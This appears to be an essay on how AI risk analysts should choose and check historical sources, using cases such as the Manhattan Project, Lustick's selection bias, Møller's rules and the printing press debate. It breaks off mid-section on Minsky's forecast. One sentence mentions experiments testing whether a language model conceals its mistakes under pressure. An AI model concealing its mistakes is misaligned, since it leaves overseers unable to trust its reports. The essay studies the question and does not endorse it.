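# How AI risk analysts should use historical accounts of technology and accidents as evidence

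## What analysts use history for, and why their sources are a problem

People who forecast what artificial intelligence will be able to do, and what harm it might cause, have little direct evidence about the systems that worry them most, because nobody has built those systems yet. Many of them argue instead from how earlier technologies spread, how governments tried to control nuclear weapons, how AI research went through booms and slumps, and how accidents happened in other industries. These arguments depend on historical accounts, meaning any later description of past events that an analyst uses as evidence, such as a scholarly history, a memoir, or an investigator's report. The analyst almost never saw the events, and usually has not read the letters and logs that survive from them.

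In 2022, for example, the philosopher Toby Ord used the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, to predict how a secret AI project would fare. As *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises it, Ord argued that even if an AI developer matched the security of Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, its key ideas would leak about as fast as they did from the American and British programmes. Rivals would stay close behind, and the leader would have very little time for safety research just before building a powerful system. Ord therefore rejected plans that put that research off until the end. His forecast rests on the historical claim that Soviet spies got important ideas out of a very well guarded project. Few readers would dispute that claim, but it is less obvious how much of the forecast it can support, which depends on what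 the history is used for.

### Four uses of history

The least demanding use of history is to show that something can happen. One well-documented case is enough, even if it isn't typical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program in 1988 that he meant to count the machines on the internet. He lost control of it, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. This shows that a program can spread further than its author intended. In the same way, Soviet espionage at Los Alamos shows that wartime security can fail.

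Showing how something happens also requires a reliable causal account. For example, the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, failed, and Hatz reports two explanations from the AI literature. Zaidi and Dafoe point to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The explanations are compatible, but they lead to different advice, and an analyst who knows only that the plan failed cannot choose between them. The designers of an AI treaty should start early and talk openly if the plan failed because of secrecy and bad timing, but they should offer better terms if it failed because of its terms.

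To estimate how often something happens, an analyst needs a defined set of cases. Forecasters call this set a reference class. The frequency of the outcome within it is the base rate, which they use as a starting estimate. If four out of twenty secret weapons programmes had lost their central ideas to a rival within five years (the numbers are invented), the base rate would be 20%. Ord's expectation that AI secrets will leak at a rate similar to that of the American and British programmes also relies on a base rate, but the evidence is thin because those programmes shared scientists and hardly count as two cases. *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, by George and Bennett, asks investigators to state the class clearly and not to pick cases because they are interesting or because data is plentiful. The right class is rarely obvious. George and Bennett note that scholars have used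 the Cuban Missile Crisis as a case of deterrence, coercive diplomacy, crisis management and negotiation. The Manhattan Project could be classed as a secret programme, a crash programme or a wartime collaboration among scientists, and each class would have its own base rate.

Frequencies are also where selection bias does the most damage. Selection bias is error that arises because the accounts or cases examined differ systematically from those left out. *Selection Bias in Comparative Politics* illustrates it with a researcher who looks at two fast-growing countries, A and B, finds a lot of some factor X in both, and concludes that X promotes growth. The conclusion assumes that countries C to G would turn out to have less of X. If they have just as much, X explains nothing. Secrecy makes the problem worse. A project that lost its secrets may leave trials, confessions and memoirs behind it,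 while a project that kept them may leave historians nothing to find, so a list compiled from published histories will tend to overstate leaks. (Leaks that nobody ever detected are missing as well, which pushes the other way. It is hard to say by how much.)

To draw a policy lesson from a past case, an analyst needs a causal account of it and some reason to think it resembles AI. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while telling the public that the science was uncertain. They conclude that AI policy should promote disclosure and independent checks. This lesson holds only if earlier disclosure could have changed what smokers and regulators did, and if AI companies resemble tobacco companies in the relevant respects. Even a perfect history of tobacco would establish only the first condition. Bommasani and colleagues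 are careful about the second, and write that they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives.

Ord's argument combines all four uses, as many such arguments do. It is good evidence that tight security can fail, but weak evidence of how often it does. Its value as advice to AI developers also depends on whether AI techniques leak the way bomb designs do, which analysts cannot learn from the history of Los Alamos.

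### From the event to the analyst

At least three steps separate a past event from the analyst who cites it. The event leaves some record, and part of that record survives. A historian finds some of what survived and infers what happened. Then the analyst reads the historian. Historians call a record made at the time, or by someone involved, a primary source. Examples include letters, logs, datasets and original papers. A secondary history is an account someone else builds from primary sources and earlier histories. A subject's historiography is the whole body of historians' writing on it, including its schools of thought and disputes.

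*The uses of history in sociology* (1991), by the British sociologist John Goldthorpe, is the classic statement of how surviving evidence limits what historians can know. Goldthorpe trained as a historian and was taught that a historical fact is "an inference from the relics", which are whatever has physically survived, such as bones, tools, buildings and, above all, documents. Historians can discover relics but can't make new ones, and fires and clear-outs keep shrinking the supply. What survives is a sample of all that could have survived, and nobody knows the properties of the sample or of the whole. Historians therefore can't correct for gaps the way a pollster who has reached too few young people can give more weight to the ones she reached.

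Goldthorpe's examples show how specific the gaps in historical records can be. Kai Erikson studied the Puritans of seventeenth-century Massachusetts to test the idea that deviance helps a community define its boundaries. He needed to know what ordinary neighbours thought, but his court records contained very little about that and mostly showed how the authorities treated Quakers and alleged witches. Michael Anderson, whose work Goldthorpe admired, could reconstruct from the census books of 1841, 1851 and 1861 which relatives lived together in Lancashire, but not what they meant to one another. Corporate history has similar gaps. Much of what Bommasani and colleagues know about the tobacco companies' internal research came out through litigation. Companies that were never sued may still have their papers, so what we know about corporate concealment depends partly on which companies were sued.

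People also add material to the record after the event. In *Feet of Clay*, a guide for reviewers of political science papers, Møller (2019) describes early medieval documents that survive only as copies of copies, in which scholars struggle to tell the original text from later additions. He adds that legal texts are often a better guide to what elites wanted than to how people lived. A company's published safety policy has the same weakness as evidence of what its staff did.

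The historian then decides which questions to ask and what is important enough to include, and fills gaps with judgment. These judgments change. Broadstreet's *The Problem of History Revisited* gives the example of feudalism, which historians once found in ancient China in a form very like Europe's. They later decided that China had not been feudal, and then that Europe had not been either. Some of them have since accepted the word again for medieval Europe, provided it is carefully defined. Historians also know how events turned out. Møller's *Reading History Forward* treats "reading history backward" as a distinct problem, one of the ways in which prior assumptions shape the selection of evidence. According to *The Problem of History* (2022), much of what people commonly believe about the past depends on narratives written long after the fact, on outdated research, or on a single contemporary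 source that is often biased.

At the last step, writers tend to drop the historian's hedges and definitions. Bommasani and colleagues write that the missed chance to secure the early internet now costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", and in the next sentence they put losses to consumers at 0.9–4.1% of GDP a year. For the American economy, the second figure is at least hundreds of billions of dollars. Each figure may correctly measure something, but a reader can no longer tell what. The chain can also grow longer, since someone who knows Ord's forecast only from Hatz's summary is relying on Hatz's account of Ord's account of what historians made of the surviving files.

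Goldthorpe noted that social scientists, unlike historians, can often generate new evidence through surveys and fieldwork designed for their question, and he thought they should not give up that advantage without a good reason. His advice applies well to AI. Analysts can run an experiment to test whether a language model conceals its mistakes under pressure, but they probably have to rely on history to judge whether rival states keep an arms agreement when one of them pulls ahead.

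### "Pick-and-mix"

Goldthorpe's main complaint was about how analysts use historians' work. He criticized a group of ambitious books that compared whole societies over centuries and took their evidence almost entirely from other people's histories. The best known was Barrington Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966). Moore wrote that there was little reason to doubt that commercially minded landowners were among the king's main opponents, and so an important cause of the English Civil War. Goldthorpe followed the citations, chiefly to R. H. Tawney and Mildred Campbell, and found very little direct evidence linking people's economic position to the side they took. The historians had relied on long series of inferences, some of them speculative, from records they knew to be incomplete, but Moore's claim included none of their caution.

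Moore was also selective about which historians he relied on. By the time he wrote, the idea that a rising gentry had brought down the king was losing ground in England, and some specialists doubted that economic interest had much to do with which side people took in the Civil War. In Goldthorpe's reading, Moore kept the older view because it made the war a successful "bourgeois revolution", which his larger theory needed. He praised the histories that helped him as excellent and dismissed less congenial ones as conservative. Goldthorpe concluded that writers in this genre enjoy "a delightful freedom to play 'pick-and-mix' in history's sweetshop".

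Theda Skocpol, another sociologist Goldthorpe criticised, had already defended the practice. She argued that most comparative studies would never happen if each had to redo the archival work, and that where specialists have produced plenty of excellent histories, it is reasonable to build on them, much as survey researchers reuse old surveys. Goldthorpe replied that survey researchers go back to the original data, whereas these sociologists reuse the conclusions. His argument is the stronger one, but Skocpol's practical point still holds. An analyst comparing five technologies is not going to work through five archives, some in languages she cannot read. She then faces the problem Goldthorpe described. To choose rationally between two secondary histories, she has to judge how each handled its primary sources, which is the work she turned to secondary histories to avoid. Skocpol herself acknowledged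 that her field had not worked out clear, agreed rules for using such histories as evidence.

*History is not bunk*, a later defence of comparative historical sociology, disputes Goldthorpe's picture of history. It likens his stress on relics to old-fashioned positivism, roughly the belief that facts exist independently of anyone's interpretation. Goldthorpe had made much the same accusation against the sociologists, for treating facts from secondary histories as ready-made building blocks. Whoever deserves the label, an analyst with two conflicting histories still has to choose between them.

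### Lustick's diagnosis

Goldthorpe showed that analysts were free to choose their sources. In *History, Historiography, and Political Science* (1996), the political scientist Ian Lustick explained why their choices tend to lean in one direction.

1. A social scientist with a theory to test uses historians' work to construct a background narrative. She then codes the narrative, turning what it says into categories or numbers that she can count.
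2. On most subjects several accounts are available, and they disagree about the facts. They also differ in their implicit theories, the often unstated assumptions about what is worth mentioning and what counts as an explanation. A historian who thinks that economic interest drives politics will write a book full of rents and prices.
3. The social scientist finds some accounts more convincing than others. These will tend to be the ones that share her assumptions, because they discuss the things her theory calls important and explain events in the way she expects.
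4. She codes from those accounts. The results fit her theory, in part because a historian with a similar theory had already sorted the facts.

The test is then circular, because the theory influenced which evidence was chosen to confirm it. This can happen without dishonesty, and Lustick calls the practice "unself-conscious".

An analyst's theory can determine which sources she uses, and those sources can then seem to confirm the theory. Suppose an analyst wants to test the theory that competition pushes AI companies into unsafe releases. She finds six AI products that failed badly, each with two accounts. One is by a business journalist, who describes the boardroom and the rush to beat a rival's launch date. The other is by an engineer, who describes the testing and the kind of input that nobody thought to try. The analyst needs to know whether there was competitive pressure. The journalists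 discuss it on the first page and the engineers barely mention it, so she works from the journalists' accounts, codes "pressure: high" six times, and reports that all six cases support the theory. A colleague who believes that failures come from immature testing methods finds the engineers' accounts more useful, and he concludes that the same six cases support his theory.

All twelve accounts could be accurate. The trouble is that each analyst would very probably have got a perfect score even if the theory were false, so the score should hardly move anyone's opinion. Six agreeing cases look like six pieces of evidence, but they come from one decision about what to read, repeated six times. (Both analysts also looked only at products that failed. Neither knows how many successful products came out under the same pressure, or after the same patchy testing.)

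Historians are open to this kind of bias too, but probably less so. The Broadstreet essay points out that a historian usually wants to understand a particular context, while a social scientist usually wants to test a particular argument, and people testing an argument are more likely to find what they are looking for. Møller and Skaaning (2021), in *The Ulysses Principle*, separate this confirmation bias from a second problem, convenience sampling, which means using whichever accounts are easiest to get. For an AI analyst, those are likely to be in English, free online and already popular with other AI analysts. Reading everything and taking a middle position does not solve the problem either. Every historical school claims to give the true account, as Isacoff (2005) observes in *Writing the Arab-Israeli Conflict*, and schools that contradict each other cannot all receive equal weight. Lustick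 did think that responsible techniques existed and that they start from studying the pattern of disagreement among historians.

### The practice in AI policy

These are old complaints about sociology and political science, where, according to the Broadstreet essay, practice has clearly improved since 1991, though not enough. Many works on AI policy now argue from history in the same way. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that use the nuclear domain to draw lessons for AI governance, and found 43. She left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendations, so the comparison is more common than that number suggests. The count also covers only one of the technologies that AI analysts draw on. Hatz gives six examples of detailed historical analysis, including Ord's,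 and notes that other authors use the nuclear precedent more broadly, to frame a strategic argument or motivate a proposal. Some authors recognize the difficulty. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that they have a sample of one and that the historical record may itself be biased.

Governments are an audience for these arguments too. Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for advice on AI policy. They argue that the science of evaluating AI is immature and that waiting for observed harm may mean waiting too long, so policymakers should also use modelling, simulation and the "rigorous analysis of historical cases to predict potential outcomes in new domains". This is reasonable, and better than ignoring the past, but their three main cases, the internet, consumer products and energy, are not a representative sample. Each is largely a story of warnings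 that went unheeded or that companies obscured. The successes (pesticide regulation, building codes, seat belts) get much shorter treatment, on the ground that their lessons take less space to explain. The cases are therefore evidence that early neglect sometimes does harm, but not of how often it does.

Bommasani and colleagues also say where their history came from, which many authors do not. They focused on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. They used newspapers, journal articles and government documents from the time, and supplemented these with scholarly secondary histories. In their statement of method, they give no rule for choosing among secondary histories when several were available.

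## Choosing which histories to rely on

Even scholars who handle sources carefully often don't explain how they chose them. *Archives and Inference* (Darnton 2018) examines a dispute over how the United States entered the Second World War. Marc Trachtenberg and John Schuessler argue that President Franklin Roosevelt covertly provoked Japan and Germany in 1941 so that a reluctant public would accept war. Dan Reiter argues that Roosevelt was trying to deter Japan and play down naval clashes in the Atlantic, and that he kept within what the public would support. Both sides quote original documents and say exactly which events they disagree about. But neither side generally explains how the documents it cites relate to those it could have cited, so readers struggle to tell whose case is stronger.

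An analyst who chooses between published histories should explain her choice to readers. This is much easier if she keeps a record from the start.

### A procedure for one analyst

An analyst should begin by writing down, in one sentence, the historical claim her argument depends on. "Nuclear secrets leak" is too loose to guide a search, but from "Soviet spies obtained the main design of the American bomb before Soviet physicists had worked it out" she can tell which books are relevant and what to look for in them.

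Next she lists the accounts that bear on that sentence, including those she doesn't expect to like. The usual mistake here is convenience sampling, which means choosing accounts because they are easy to find. It is also called the "drunkard's search", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. Cirone and Spirling, in *Turning History into Data*, remark that people doing historical work don't realize they are searching this way. Good places to start are the bibliography of a recent specialist history and reviews in history journals, since reviewers tend to name the rival camps.

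She then sorts the list by author, date, school and sources:

- **Author.** She notes whether the writer is a historian, a social scientist, a participant, a company employee or a journalist.
- **Date.** The date of the evidence matters as well as the date of publication. The historian Chris Wickham published a large study of early medieval Europe in 2005, but as Møller points out, he had collected most of the evidence between 1997 and 2000, and he warned that the archaeology would go out of date first.
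- **School.** This means the writer's general view of what drives events, which reviewers will often state more plainly than the writer does.
- **Sources.** She notes which archives the writer used, in which languages, and whom the writer interviewed. Two books that take a story from the same memoir give her one source for it.

The analyst makes her choice only after doing this, and she writes down why she kept some histories and set others aside. Darnton notes that historians tend to assume a scholar should work through all the relevant surviving records, while political scientists search for evidence on a particular point. A targeted search is defensible only if the searcher says where it stopped and why. Historians offer few models for such a statement. Marc Bloch, the French medievalist, thought every serious history should contain passages explaining how its author could know what he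 was about to say. Few of his colleagues agreed. The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison thought courses on historical method were not worth the time.

### Lustick's four strategies

Choosing among histories is the hard step, and Lustick proposed four strategies for doing it when historians disagree. The origins of the Cold War are a convenient test because historians' positions are so distinct. Beach and Pedersen describe three schools in *Process-Tracing Methods*. Most of the first historians, writing in the 1950s, blamed the Soviet Union. Revisionists in the 1960s blamed American expansion in pursuit of economic interests. Postrevisionists in the 1970s mostly blamed misunderstandings that the two sides could at least partly have avoided. Suppose an analyst cites the Cold War as a precedent to argue that governments racing to build AI could stumble into conflict through misperception.

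She could rely on one school and say so. She would write that, on the postrevisionist account, misperception was a main cause. This is quick and honest, and she avoids combining books that use the same words differently. But her conclusion then depends on that school being right, so a reader who agrees with the revisionists has no reason to accept it. The circularity that Lustick diagnosed also remains, although readers can now see it.

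She could instead try to explain why the accounts vary. Perhaps later historians had documents that earlier ones lacked, or the schools were asking different questions, or each was reacting to the politics of its own decade. If new documents account for the change, she has a good reason to prefer the later work. Lustick also thought that studying historiography this way could give a researcher more observations than variables, which a handful of historical cases rarely does. But this strategy takes the most work of the four, because she has to learn a field's internal history before she can use its results. She might also wrongly infer that a historian's claim was false because the historian had political reasons to believe it.

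A third strategy is to use only what the differing accounts agree on. If historians who blame Moscow and historians who blame Washington both describe the same misreading of the same telegram, the misreading probably happened. But rival schools tend to agree about events and dates and disagree about causes, so the analyst may end up with a reliable chronology and nothing to say about misperception. Agreement can also mislead. Beach and Pedersen explain that a second account adds nothing to the first when both draw on the same earlier source. All three schools might also miss the same facts, for example if none of them could read the Soviet files.

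Finally, the analyst could rely on the accounts she thinks are best and state which others she rejected and why. This suits most working analysts because it lets them use their judgment while showing critics which choices to challenge. But it takes space, and it is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because an analyst who has already chosen the books that suit her theory can nearly always find a respectable reason for rejecting the others.

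Beach and Pedersen repeat Lustick's advice to learn the schools of historians and compare across them, and they add that a researcher should pick the work that tests her theory hardest. Someone testing a theory about misperception should therefore not take her evidence from the postrevisionists. To use invented numbers, suppose a postrevisionist book would report serious misperception with probability 95% if it really mattered and 80% if it didn't, because the author looks for it everywhere. For a book from the 1950s, the figures might be 40% and 10%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is about 1.2 for the postrevisionist book and 4 for the older one, so a report of serious misperception is much stronger evidence when it comes from the historian unsympathetic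 to the theory.

The advice also seems to go too far, judging by the same numbers. If the postrevisionist looked for misperception and did not report any, the ratio is 5% to 20%, or 0.25, which is strong evidence against the theory. If the older historian did not report any, the ratio is 60% to 90%, or about 0.67, which is much weaker evidence. The analyst should read both books and pay most attention when either author reports something she would not expect from that author's school.

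### Tying oneself to the mast

An analyst can still pick whichever of these strategies gives the answer she wants. Møller and Skaaning try to remove some of that freedom with what they call the Ulysses principle. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast before they reach the Sirens, so that he can hear their song without being lured to his death. A researcher should likewise commit to criteria for selecting histories before she knows which ones support her. Their criteria concern whether a historian's concepts match the researcher's, what theoretical standpoint the historian writes from, and whether the evidence is up to date.

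Møller later expanded these into five working rules, in his essay for Broadstreet:

1. Take historical facts mainly from professional historians or archaeologists. Social scientists have often already selected the evidence to suit a theory, and anyone who borrows from them borrows the selection too.
2. Prefer relatively recent work, because new evidence keeps changing what historians think they know.
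3. Make sure that the historian's concepts match your own, and document the match. If one historian counts any spy's report as a leak and another counts only reports that changed the rival's design, the analyst cannot put their figures in one column.
4. Where possible, use specific concepts that are easy to apply. "Year of the first successful test" is better than "technological leadership". Specific concepts also make it harder to draw analogies that ignore differences between places and periods.
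5. Give page references for specific facts, so that others can check them.

The first two rules could have prevented a mistake that Møller describes elsewhere. Social scientists often repeat that King Alfonso IX summoned the first representative assembly in León in 1188. Townspeople chosen in some way by their cities did attend, but there is no evidence that they had legal authority to act for their towns, which is what defines a medieval representative assembly. Medievalists now date the use of such representatives at assemblies to the reigns of two popes between 1198 and 1227. Social scientists took the error from older histories, and later writers repeated it without checking.

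The rules are easy to state, but Møller says they are hard to follow. He admits that much of his earlier work broke them and that he still struggles to write up results with the proper reservations. He suspects this is partly because journals reward a clear story. People who write policy briefs on AI probably feel the same pressure and have less space for caveats.

### The four-point check

A reader who doesn't know the period can still check someone else's work with a shorter version of these rules. In his guide for reviewers, Møller suggests asking whether the historical claims rest mainly on historians, whether those historians are reasonably recent, whether the writer recognizes that interpretations differ and tries to decide between them, and whether the writer gives page references. He treats the check as a warning signal, not a pass-or-fail test.

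He tried it on two articles about how western Europe came to have limited government. In the first, from 2015, Alexander Salter argued that medieval rulers governed well because political authority came bundled with property, much as a shareholder has both a stake in a company and a vote. The argument is mainly theoretical, but it holds only if something like a "shareholder state" really existed. Salter cited six authorities at the key point, but only one was a general historian, writing in 1975, and one other was a legal historian, writing in 1983. He gave no page references for historical claims and did not mention that medievalists disagree. None of the six works was mainly about whether medieval kingdoms resembled shareholder states, so without page numbers a reader who wanted to check would have to search whole books for a point that may have been made only in passing.

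The second article, by Salter and Young (2018), did better. It built on a 1930 argument by the German historian Otto Hintze that two-chamber assemblies resisted absolute monarchs more effectively than three-chamber ones. Salter and Young gave page numbers, but their descriptions of how the assemblies worked came mainly from works first published in 1922, 1930, 1939 and 1975, and they said they took the two types as "historical givens". A reader would want to know whether historians still accept Hintze's distinction.

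Møller showed that readers had almost no way of telling whether either article was wrong, though he did not show that either was. He also showed that the journals' reviewers had not made the writers address this. An analyst could run the check in minutes on any AI policy report that argues from history. It would not catch a writer who cites recent historians with page numbers but chooses only those who support the argument, unless the analyst also knows which historians were left out.

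### Where the rules give way

The rule to prefer recent work is the easiest to misuse. Møller observes that new historical research often gets published because it overturns or questions earlier beliefs. If so, the newest book on a subject is more likely than the average book to reject the accepted view, and some of these reversals do not last. For example, an analyst who looked up feudalism at the wrong time would have discarded a concept that medievalists have since partly readopted.

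He would presumably reply that the rule includes the word "mainly", and that he asks only whether older interpretations still satisfy specialists. That is fair, but it also helps to ask why opinion changed. Wickham could justify a new history of the early Middle Ages by pointing out that the archaeological evidence had grown tenfold within a couple of decades, and in some countries a hundredfold. That is an excellent reason to put older books aside. The case is less clear when the documents stay the same and the framework changes. Older historians influenced by Marxism saw the religious sects of the English Civil War as expressions of class hostility. More recent historians have dropped that framework and see much more variety in what the sects believed. The newer view may well be better, but its date alone doesn't show that it is.

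The preference for historians has a similar weakness. Møller concedes that historians have theories too, and that they sometimes use social science theories that social scientists abandoned long ago. He still expects their work to be less distorted on average, which seems right, but his footnotes include an exception. Salter and Young took Hintze's argument from a book by Thomas Ertman, a political scientist. Møller thinks Ertman probably applied Hintze's categories to the map of Europe better than Hintze did, and notes that Ertman corrected a mistake about Castile. If Salter and Young had followed the rules strictly, they would have relied on Hintze, the historian who made the mistake. Møller objects that they never explained why Ertman was a good choice, and an analyst who breaks the rule should be ready to explain the choice.

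The rules also conflict. An older book may define its terms just as the analyst does, while every recent one uses a different definition. The only recent account may be by an economist rather than a historian. Møller accepts these trade-offs and advises researchers to give priority to whichever rules seem most relevant to the project. This weakens the rules, because an analyst who ranks them after seeing the books can usually choose a ranking that favours the book she prefers. She can avoid most of this problem by ranking the rules before looking at the books. Recency might rank first for a claim about technical facts that new archives keep revealing, and matching concepts probably should for a count of cases.

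Asking a historian to check the work may bias the assessment. Møller argues against using historians as reviewers for political science journals because they value detail and complexity, and would almost certainly be too hard on any broad comparison, even if an editor told them to judge it as political science. Historians also belong to schools of thought, so a Marxist historian would be too critical of an article that relied on rival schools, and the editor probably would not know to discount the review.

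These are good reasons not to let one historian decide whether an article is published, but weaker reasons not to consult historians at all. Møller's own standard for a historical claim is whether it would satisfy people who know the literature well, most of whom are historians. An analyst can ask them narrower questions, such as which important books are missing from her list, or whether any specialist would reject a particular sentence. A historian can answer both without approving of grand comparisons. Asking someone from another school the same questions would deal with much of the second objection.

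### Reading history backward

None of the five rules directly addresses what Møller calls reading history backward. Someone who knows how a story ended tends to select the evidence and causes that lead to that ending and overlook the rest. This is closely related to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to see it as more predictable than it was.

Møller's example concerns unemployment insurance funds, which trade unions run in some countries (the Ghent system) and the state runs in others. Studies of the years after 1960 found that more workers joined unions in the Ghent countries. Scholars inferred that left-wing parties must have set up Ghent systems before the Second World War. Rasmussen and Pontusson (2017) collected data going back to 1900 and found that the system by itself had no effect on union membership. The effect came from state subsidies that grew in the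 decades after 1945. The parties that favoured Ghent systems before the war were mostly social liberals, while social democrats usually preferred insurance run by the state. The earlier scholars had mistaken a later consequence of the system for the original motive.

In his Broadstreet essay, Møller tentatively suggests that researchers avoid definitions designed for later periods and consider whether the causes that created an institution differ from those that later sustained it. In recent work on medieval parliaments, social scientists ignored both suggestions when they defined parliaments as institutions that constrain rulers and asked what allowed them to do so. At first, rulers called parliaments when it suited them, as a way of exercising power. An analyst who wants lessons for AI from the International Atomic Energy Agency could make the same mistake. The agency inspects civilian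 nuclear sites around the world today, but when governments founded it in 1957, sharing civilian nuclear technology was a large part of its purpose. Their reasons for joining then may be weak evidence of why states would accept inspections of AI.

Møller's main remedy is to read what historians have written on the subject with an open mind before testing anything, looking for explanations as well as facts. The historian J. H. Hexter called the opposite approach "source-mining", which means searching indexes for one narrow topic. Beach and Pedersen give nearly the reverse of Møller's advice for archives. They say researchers should work out what evidence would test their theory before they go. They quote a story in which Sherlock Holmes finds a half-burned match that a police inspector has missed, and explains that he saw it only because he was looking for it.

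Each side is right about a different stage, and Møller says that systematic selection and testing should follow the open reading. But this is a problem for an analyst who also wants to bind herself to criteria in advance, because once she has read widely, she knows which criteria will favour her theory. The best order is probably to write the general criteria first (what kinds of author, how recent, which definitions), then read openly, then fix the list of accounts, and then begin coding. If the reading convinces her that a criterion was foolish, she can change it and record the change.

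### Participants, firms and journalists

Møller developed his rules for subjects such as medieval Europe, which professional historians have studied for generations. Much of what AI analysts want to know about technology is more recent, and the available accounts are often a founder's memoir, a company's official history and a journalist's book based on interviews. An analyst who follows a rule of preferring professional historians may find nothing to use. She then has to go back to the reasons for the rule and ask what each writer could have known and what he wanted readers to believe.

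Beach and Pedersen, who have diplomacy and politics in mind, treat a memoir as accurate evidence only of what its author wants others to believe happened. People also exaggerate how close they were to events. Before the Cuban Missile Crisis, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, did not learn about the missiles until after the Americans had found them, yet some historians have used him as an inside source on the decisions that led to the crisis. An early engineer at a technology company may know as little about what its board discussed. Memories also drift towards the published version as participants read one another's accounts. An admission that damages its author is more credible, because people rarely invent such admissions.

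Analysts should treat official company histories as Beach and Pedersen treat government archives, by asking why some documents are available and others are not. Governments sometimes release only the documents that favour their version of events, and a company that opens its files to a chosen author can select in the same way. Beach and Pedersen would use newspapers for background and the order of events, but would want other kinds of source before accepting a causal claim. They quote the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik's complaint that journalists generally repeat official justifications or the conventional wisdom of the moment. This is somewhat harsh on investigative reporters, who may have seen documents that nobody else has, so the analyst should find out whether they did.

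These checks apply only to histories that have been written, so they can't show which subjects historians have neglected. David Edgerton, a British historian of technology, argued in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that historians concentrate on invention and the first uses of new things, and neglect the technologies that people actually used. For example, the German army of the Second World War relied heavily on horses, though readers associate it with tanks and rockets. Historians also favour successful inventions, although most inventions fail. An analyst could follow all five of Møller's rules, citing recent work by professional historians with page numbers, and still rely almost entirely on histories of inventions that succeeded.

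An analyst making a claim about how new technologies usually fare has to look beyond the existing books, however well she chooses them, because they mostly cover successes. She has to identify specific failures in the trade press, patent records and company reports of the time, then search for anything written about them. If she finds little, she should say so and narrow the claim to technologies that succeeded. The bias matters less for other claims. For example, a single good history of a successful invention can still show how one company kept or lost a secret.

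### Eisenstein against Johns

Analysts who compare AI to the printing press face a dispute of this kind. The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing transformed European learning. Scribes introduced new errors each time they copied a text, whereas a press produced hundreds of nearly identical copies. Scholars in different cities could therefore discuss the same page, and a publisher could correct mistakes in the next edition. The mapmaker Abraham Ortelius improved his atlas with corrections that readers sent him. Eisenstein called this new stability "typographical fixity" and thought it helped make modern science possible.

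Adrian Johns, a historian of science, attacked this idea in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing that fixity was not a property of the press. In seventeenth-century London, printers pirated one another's books, editions differed, and readers often could not be sure that a book was genuine. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published the observations of John Flamsteed, the Astronomer Royal, against his wishes, and Flamsteed later burned most of the copies. In Johns's view, people made printed books trustworthy through guild rules, the reputations of booksellers, and the conventions of bodies such as the Royal Society. The two historians debated the matter in the *American Historical Review* in 2002 without reaching agreement.

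Suppose an analyst wants to claim that AI systems which write fluent text will make public knowledge more reliable, as printing did, without much need for new institutions. Sorting the two books would give her something like this:

| | Eisenstein | Johns |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 1979 | 1998 |
| Main setting | Europe from the mid-fifteenth century | London, mostly in the seventeenth century |
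| Main sources | Other historians' work | Archives and books of the period |
| Main comparison | Printing with copying by hand | Printing with the reliability people later attributed to it |
| Where reliability came from | Chiefly the technology | Chiefly the people and institutions around it |

An analyst who relies on Eisenstein, and says so, can still argue that if printing itself made knowledge more reliable, AI might too. If she relies on Johns instead, she would reach nearly the opposite conclusion. She would expect a long period of confusion that ends only when people build ways to establish which texts to trust, and she would advise governments and companies to start building them now.

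Trying to explain why the accounts differ is more useful here than choosing a side. The table suggests that the historians are partly answering different questions. A printed book could be much more uniform than a manuscript, and a Londoner in 1660 might still not trust it. Both books are consistent with the claim that printing made reliable knowledge cheaper to produce, but that readers benefited fully only after others had done a great deal of work to establish trust. For AI, this would mean that the technology might help eventually, but that the timing depends on institutions.

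An analyst who used only what Eisenstein and Johns agree on would have much less evidence. Both accept that printing greatly increased the number of books and that printed books mattered to science. Neither point shows whether AI will make knowledge more reliable, so she would have to drop the claim that it will.

Møller's rules alone don't decide between Eisenstein and Johns. Both are professional historians. Johns's book is more recent, but both books are now old enough that the recency rule is mainly a reason to look for later work. The rule about matching concepts helps most, because the analyst has to say what she means by "reliable" to apply it. If she means that everyone sees the same text, Eisenstein is the better guide, but the comparison with AI then looks poor, since a chatbot can give every user a different answer. If she means that readers have good grounds for believing what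 they read, Johns studied the question more directly, and his account is also the harder test of her original claim.

The analyst might record that she relied mainly on Johns, because her claim is about trust and he worked from records of the period, and that she used Eisenstein for the comparison with manuscripts. She would add that Johns's evidence comes largely from one city, and that histories of the book trade elsewhere could change her mind. She should also note, following Edgerton, that Eisenstein and Johns both wrote about a technology that succeeded, so she can't learn from either how often a new way of producing text fails.

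## Tracing a claim back to its first source

A carefully chosen history can still contain a false quotation, and analysts also pick up claims from conference talks, blog posts and one another's reports. If an argument depends on a claim, the analyst should find out where the claim came from. She can do this in five steps:

1. Find the earliest statement of the claim. Follow each citation to the work it names, and stop only at a work that cites nothing earlier.
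2. Read that statement in context, including the surrounding pages and whatever else the author said on the subject at the time.
3. Ask who could have known. Someone who was in the room can report a remark, but someone writing thirty years later can usually only repeat it.
4. Look for denials and corrections, and ask when people made them and what they stood to gain.
5. Compare the later versions with the first, and write down any date, number or hedge that changed.

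### Minsky's "three to eight years"

People who argue that AI researchers have always overpromised tend to use the same few quotations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced several of them for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to know how past forecasts should affect its expectations about AI.

In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot built at Stanford. Darrach reported that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had told him that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years" and would reach genius level a few months later.

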